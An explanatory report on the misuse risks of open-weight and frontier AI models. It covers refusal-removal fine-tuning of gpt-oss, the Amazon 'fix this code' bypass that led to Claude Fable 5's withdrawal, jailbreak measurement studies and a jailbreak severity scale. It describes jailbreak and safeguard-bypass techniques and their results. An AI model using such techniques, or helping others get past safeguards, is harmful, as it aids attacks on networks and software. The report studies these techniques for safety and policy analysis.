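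### Why publishing the weights changes the decision

Publishing a model's weights lets users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change, and it lets researchers study the model directly.

A developer that releases a model's weights also permanently loses most of its means of preventing misuse. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that the developer can't monitor private copies, ban users, make anyone run a classifier or withdraw the model. Users can train the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusals of such requests close to zero without lowering its score on graduate-level science questions. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models that other people had modified to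 remove refusals.

Before publishing a model, the developer needs to know what it could do if a skilled attacker removed its refusals and trained it further. Filtering the training data can still count in the model's favour, but only for as long as the attacker would need to undo its effects.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure this worst case. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and applied OpenAI's own training methods to the larger version of the model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

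For biology, the researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. The model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's four main tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

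In cybersecurity, the retrained model also stayed below o3. Without hints, it could not complete any of five simulated networks. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might make that many attempts, but one inside a live network would risk detection.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested this by training the model as an attacker might, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model still did not reach the threshold. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most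 tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give its rivals' models the same training. But it may have understated the worst case, because the researchers had limited data, used simple tools and didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A published model also stays available while people find better ways to use it, so an attacker today could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025.

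### The newest Chinese open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, UK AISI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025.

The results of a safeguard test can depend a lot on how the requests are worded. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks without such a purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. CAISI didn't test a version with the refusals removed, though anyone with the weights could make one. Z.ai published no results of its own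 on cyber capability or safeguards.

The next leading model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Forkast.

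Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since caught up with the US models of last summer. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while Kimi ran as Moonshot released it and refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, and by November anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

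Governments could still limit such releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that China's leaders want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them. But new rules would not recall copies already in use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track.

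Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows a problem with judging a release by how much it adds to what is already public. A developer applying that test to cybersecurity could now publish a model as good as Mythos 5 at attacking networks and argue that little had changed. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of releases that each add little could gradually raise the risk from open-weight models to high or critical levels. They advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as how much it adds.

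## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer. The US government had heard of a jailbreak and restricted who could use the model. Anthropic could withdraw it in one evening because it keeps the weights private, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. Officials wanted the jailbreak fixed. Anthropic and many security experts replied that the researchers behind it had only got the model to repair faulty code, which is one of the main things programmers pay for. The dispute quickly shifted from the safeguard to how much the model's answers would help an attacker.

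### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites another person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

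Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already poor. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

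On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent by phone that the new models could be jailbroken. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud business. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5's safeguards, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

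The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States.

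Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in America. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Much of what is public about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

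By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 did. The researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, which took several more steps and some manual work.

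The second request works because a model has to find a flaw to repair it. Suppose the thief from the dental example asks the model to fix the booking system's code. He can compare the corrected copy with the original and see from the changed lines where the flaw was. If he also asks for a test of the repair, the test has to trigger the flaw in the old version but not in the new one. He can then run that test against a dental practice that hasn't installed the patch.

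According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris accepted that someone could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. But a proof of concept may do no more than crash a program. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos notable, which was to find several flaws and chain them into an attack by itself.

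Other accounts made the result sound worse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises public reports that the bypass gave access to unrestricted abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attack code. Those reports don't fit Moussouris's description of known and planted flaws. On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned a small number of known, minor flaws, but on 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

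Anthropic then gave the same material to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. Anthropic tried eight models on the single exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about the technique. If even Haiku 4.5 can do a task, the task is too easy to show what a stronger model would add. Easy flaws were a reasonable way to test whether Fable 5 would refuse, but they can't show how much harm a bypass could do. To learn that, someone would have to give Fable 5 a program with a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find, and ask it to fix the code. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement gave no results for a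 test like this.

### Why a chat needed an export licence

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that one company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect without the public rulemaking that a general restriction would need.

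Lutnick cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

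Neither power depends on a jailbreak. The legal case was about who might obtain the models, while the public case was about whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed. This difference helps explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 didn't have Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so getting past them would reveal nothing about it, but a foreign intelligence service would want it at least as much as Fable 5.

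The order also assumed that using a model counts as exporting it. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But Fable 5 customers send prompts and receive answers, and never get the weights. Mayer Brown cites Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the software stays where it is. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

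Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government could reply. The government's best argument may be distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Access would then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rules already exempt compiled programs, which people can also laboriously reverse-engineer. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. That would have fit the worry about jailbreaks better, since jailbreaks matter because of what the model writes. But Lutnick's order named the two models, not any particular kind of answer.

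Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations behind it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the capability in question was unique to one model and whether the department had judged every model by the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

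### Whose word each claim rests on

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version in a post on X that weekend. In Nolan's paraphrase, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly and hoped that Fable 5 would return soon.

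Refusing to withdraw the model and refusing to fix the jailbreak are separate accusations. The first is fairly well supported, since even by the Anthropic source's timeline, the company kept Fable 5 online for hours after the 90-minute deadline. The second depends on the administration's account. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to the company said it had not refused to resolve the matter. Amodei could have argued that the bypass was minor and still been willing to work on it.

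eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* adds that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded that the guardrails could be stripped away. If so, the government had technical evidence of its own. But the phrase could mean that the NSA also got Fable 5 to repair faulty code, which would add little to Amazon's report. Or it could mean that the agency reached everything Mythos 5 can do, which would be a universal jailbreak of the kind that Anthropic said nobody had found.

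Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which suggests the more serious reading. If other companies brought their own findings, officials may have seen evidence that Moussouris had not. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

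| Claim | Who made it | What others say |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could do everything shown in the report | Anthropic, from its own tests | The open letter's signatories say that several other models can do similar code reviews |
| The requests were ordinary defensive work | Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request | Anthropic agrees |
| Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak | Sacks and unnamed administration sources | A source close to Anthropic denies it |
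| The workaround opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities | Fox Business | Anthropic denies it, and Moussouris describes something much narrower |
| The NSA found that the guardrails could be stripped away | Press reports | Anthropic says testers found no universal jailbreak |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources in Semafor | Semafor could not tell what the evidence was, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks |

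Some people suspected that the jailbreak was not the real reason for the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to the company raised serious questions about its motives (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Axios' sources on the government side put much of the blame on Anthropic's manner, and one said that the company and the administration "just speak in different languages". The more personal relations drove the decision, the less the case shows about how the government would treat a similar jailbreak of another company's model.

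### The demand for guardrails that nobody can break

Three days after the shutdown, Axios reported that one way to bring the models back was to ensure that nobody could jailbreak them, but that this might be impossible. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had disclosed that possibility at launch. By the official's standard, a developer would be better off claiming that its safeguards were perfect than disclosing their limits.

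Anthropic replied that perfect resistance is probably beyond any developer at present, and that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The record supports the first point, as the UK AI Security Institute had managed to jailbreak every system it had tested by the time of its trends report. Testing also can't prove that no jailbreak exists. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with the result satisfies

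$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The public competition before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts, which puts an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the success rate. Another million attempts of the same quality could still produce about 30 universal jailbreaks.

Moussouris argued that Amazon's researchers had not got past a guardrail. She said that what the report described "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse at defence. Defenders need to be able to ask a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it. Her objection would apply even to a classifier that no prompt could fool, because it would still have to allow or block those requests.

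On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the controls and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). SC Media counted 126 signatories, including people from Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

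Two critics thought the signatories were being inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the controls, complained that some of them had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down. Zack Korman, the co-founder of a security start-up, said that the letter's statements contradicted each other, and that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The criticism is fair, because defenders lose little from the withdrawal of Fable 5 if other models are about as good. The letter is convincing on the code reviews in Amazon's report but less so on building attacks, at which Mythos 5 had succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test on Firefox.

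### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the shutdown, and Cairncross joined a meeting at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to the company that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was not clear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

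Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the government had cleared the model without cyber classifiers before Fable 5, which had them. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a classifier's ability to recognise a dangerous request. A list works regardless of what users ask for, but it covers only people the government is willing to vet, so it did not help Fable 5's ordinary customers.

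Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the reported commitments requires Fable 5 to meet a set level of resistance to jailbreaks, so the idea of unbreakable guardrails seems to have been dropped.

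Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. Besides early access to new models and their safeguards, it promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on misuse before publication. It would set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, provide computing power for government testing, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. These promises fit the executive order of 2 June, which had set up a voluntary system for sharing models before release. But Anthropic faced the threat of new controls, so it is hard to call its participation entirely voluntary.

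Amazon's warning had set off the shutdown, but its cloud business, AWS, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that it was excited to offer Fable 5 to customers again.

### What the new classifier separated

Although Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier against it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how much more often, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless requests it blocks for each use of the technique it stops.

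Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had also said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment in July might therefore have seen a notice about the change of model but got much the same result. On Anthropic's evidence, the new classifier did almost nothing to reduce the danger shown in the report.

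The classifier may have done more to stop attackers from finding flaws that only Fable 5 can find. An attacker who asks Fable 5 to fix a program containing such a flaw now gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which will probably miss it. But so does the programmer who maintains the program, and these are the cases where Fable 5 would help her most. Both lose a lot when the flaw is too hard for Opus 4.8 to find, but little otherwise. The classifier therefore kept Fable 5 from doing some useful work along with the dangerous work.

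Moussouris was right that the fix would hinder defenders, but the prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong in one respect. If the classifier could not distinguish Amazon's technique from ordinary debugging, blocking 99% of uses of the technique would also have blocked about 99% of ordinary debugging, and Fable 5 would have been nearly useless to programmers. It wasn't, so the classifier must have detected something distinctive, perhaps the series of steps that turned patches into test scripts. A determined attacker could try to disguise those steps. The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in the report, and Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions.

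Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, not a published finding. If it is accurate, the department's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose reported failure had led the department to act. That could still be consistent with the NSA's reported conclusion, because safeguards that are very hard to get past can still fail. Outsiders would need the test results to judge. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, though CAISI did publish its assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

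By September, Anthropic let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Amazon's researchers would no longer have needed their workaround, because users could now ask for a review of code for security issues, which Fable 5 had refused. Anthropic still blocked ordinary customers from developing working attacks. That is a better place to draw the line, since most programmers need to find flaws and few need to exploit them. A script that tests a patch is still close to the line, because it has to trigger the flaw to show that the patch works.

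## Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

A simple count of jailbreaks treats one that gets a model to write an insult the same as one that gets it to break into a bank's network. When US officials learned that Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, they and Anthropic had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

Developers will keep needing such a scale because they can't eliminate jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or what an attacker would get from them.

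### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they let through. With a minor jailbreak, the request that gets through falls within the classifier's safety margin, so it is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to produce one specific dangerous thing, such as a working attack on a particular program. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for each task. Anthropic expected people to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones.

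Suppose testers find 40 minor jailbreaks in one model and one universal jailbreak in another. Almost any attacker would rather have the universal jailbreak, even though the first model is 40 times worse by number of jailbreaks.

Definitions of "universal" also differ in breadth. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, grades universality in three steps. It gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that worked for hacking, weapons and sexual content. A jailbreak that worked for all of hacking and nothing else would be universal by Anthropic's definition, but it would reach only the middle step of CNAS's scale.

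How dangerous a jailbreak is, even a universal one, depends on what the model can do. In April 2026, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The same technique would be of very little use to an attacker if the model couldn't hack.

### What 7,826 harmful requests showed

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* counts jailbreaks carefully, but the count still leaves a lot out. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from hate speech to malware. An uncensored open-weight model acted as the attacker, rewording each request to try to get an answer from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Five judge models from five companies then read every apparent success, which counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them found the answer harmful.

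Each of the three models faced 15,652 attempts across two kinds of attack. In a persuasion attack, the attacker reframed the request once and got no feedback. In a search attack, the attacker kept revising its prompts based on the model's replies.

| Percentage of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed jailbreaks, all subjects | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Confirmed jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 9.24 | 0.28 | 1.17 |
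| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Success of search attacks, when the model replied | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Success of persuasion attacks, when the model replied | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Fable 5.1 did worst overall, but in cybersecurity the attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's weakest categories were economic crime and social harms such as harassment. Organizations that worry about different harms, such as a bank and a school, could reasonably disagree about which model is safer.

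The raw totals are even more misleading, because the models faced very different numbers of attempts. The study confirmed 1,315 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 in about 67,000 attempts, and 1,282 of Fable 5.1 in fewer than 16,000. Most of the extra attempts on Opus 4.8 used fixed tricks, such as encoding the request, which worked less than 0.2% of the time.

Nearly half of the attempts on Fable 5 got an empty reply, which no judge could call harmful. When Fable 5 did reply, search attacks succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8. The study concludes that Fable 5's advantage against these attacks came largely from declining to answer. That matters to someone judging how well the model itself resists attacks. For someone judging the product, an empty reply to a harmful request is a success, as long as harmless requests don't get empty replies too. A test with only harmful requests can't show whether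 they do.

The results also depend on how many of the judges' five votes are required. Opus 4.8's rate would be 10.39% if one vote were enough and 1.37% if all five were needed. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 under the two loosest rules, and Fable 5 did best under every rule. The researchers attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, so some of the gap between the two Fable models may come from a better attacker.

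The biggest limitation, which even perfect judging wouldn't fix, is that the judges decided whether an answer was harmful without trying it out or checking whether an attacker could have got it from a search engine. The study therefore measures how often the safeguards failed but provides little evidence about what an attacker would have gained.

Public trackers mostly have the same limitation. Gray Swan publishes success rates per attempt, and the December index from Artificial Analysis includes a test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The cost figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* do show who could afford a jailbreak, but a cheap jailbreak of a weak model may do less harm than an expensive jailbreak of a strong one.

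### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun developing with other companies after the shutdown. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

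| Axis | What raters judge | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
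| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, and the finder kept it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak could take an expert prompter days to set up and still produce attacks that would save a professional hacker weeks. Raters lower the capability gain when the model's answers are unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists ten flaws and only one is real, for example, the attacker still needs the expertise to tell which one.

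Raters add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. Adding makes sense if the scores behave like logarithms, and Anthropic does call the scale "logarithmic in spirit". For four underlying factors $x_1$ to $x_4$,

$$\log x_1 + \log x_2 + \log x_3 + \log x_4 = \log(x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4)$$

so each extra point multiplies the estimated danger. But on such a scale, a score of zero means multiplying by one. A famous, easy and broad jailbreak would get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic deals with this through a separate rule: if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

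Under that rule, the difference between no capability gain and a small one can change the rating a lot. A jailbreak that scores full marks on the other three axes gets the lowest rating if its capability gain is zero, but all its other points count if the gain is even one point. Arguments over future jailbreaks will probably be fiercest about whether there is any gain, as they were over Amazon's.

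Raters may use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it. They might raise it if a single output is alarming enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others that are still unfixed.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples of how the scale applies. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. Getting the model to reproduce an SQL injection (a standard way to slip commands into a website's database) from common tutorials would be CJS-0.

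### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs used to keep logs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic imagines that someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could. The jailbreak would have scored well above zero for capability gain, because it would have given the attacker a way into servers all over the world that nobody was defending. If someone jailbroke a present-day model and got it to find the same flaw, the gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

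The model gives the same answer in both cases. The rating falls, even if the safeguard is as weak as before, because other tools can now provide comparable help. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and perhaps a list of the tools the raters had in mind.

### Comparing the jailbroken model with other tools

Testers can show that a jailbreak works without knowing anything about other models, but to rate its severity on Anthropic's scale, they must carefully compare the models' capabilities.

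Take the earlier example of 100 planted flaws, of which the model finds 80 with its safeguards off. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to find 70 of them, and that free tools can also find 70. The jailbreak seems to add nothing. But if the two sets have only 60 flaws in common, the attacker gains ten. With $J$ for the flaws that the jailbroken model finds and $T$ for those that available tools find, the gain is

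$$G = |J| - |J \cap T| = 70 - 60 = 10$$

If a company then releases a public model that finds all 70, $G$ drops to zero, even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

Raters can't simply use the 80 flaws from the test without safeguards, because some jailbreaks make a model worse at the task. They also can't rely on the few examples a researcher sends in, as Amazon's did, because $J$ includes everything the technique would unlock.

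Counting flaws isn't always enough either. As Mitchell describes the framework, a jailbreak can also be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or money that an attack requires. If a scanner takes a month to find the flaws that the jailbroken model finds in an hour, $G$ is zero even though the jailbreak saves an attacker nearly a month.

Testers can measure whether a safeguard failed without knowing what the model can do, but they need to know that to judge how much the failure matters. A regulator that received only safeguard test results could not produce a CJS rating from them.

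### Who does the scoring

A developer has obvious reasons to give jailbreaks of its own product a low severity score. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers contest the severity of what FAR.AI's researchers find, set their own timetables for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act at all.

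The rule against lowering a score gives only limited protection, because it applies after the raters have scored the four axes. A developer that wanted a CJS-0 could get one without overruling the calculation. It could choose easy examples for the comparison, or a generous list of rival tools, and find no capability gain.

CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, assess severity instead. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry. A single developer is badly placed to make that comparison, which would have been useful in June. But the government was also a party to the June dispute, and if an agency never published its tests, outsiders would find its rating about as hard to check as one from Anthropic.

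Most of the evidence will come from outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave writes that no other frontier developer offers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

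The discoverability axis can give researchers in these programmes a reason to publish a jailbreak. A technique that took months of specialist work and that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero on this axis, while a public one gets the top score. A researcher who thinks the developer has underrated a jailbreak could therefore raise its score by publishing it. The higher score would be correct, because publication makes the jailbreak more dangerous, but for the same reason publishing would be a very bad way to settle the disagreement.

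### When the baseline keeps rising

Deciding what to compare a model with was already a problem before anyone made such comparisons for jailbreaks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, calls this "baselining challenge" an open question.

One difficulty is that every release raises the baseline for measuring capability gain. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocked the same skill at attacking networks would score much lower for capability gain than it would have in June. The lower score is appropriate for deciding whether to take Fable 5 off the market, since withdrawing it would barely hinder an attacker, but it doesn't mean that the danger of such attacks has fallen.

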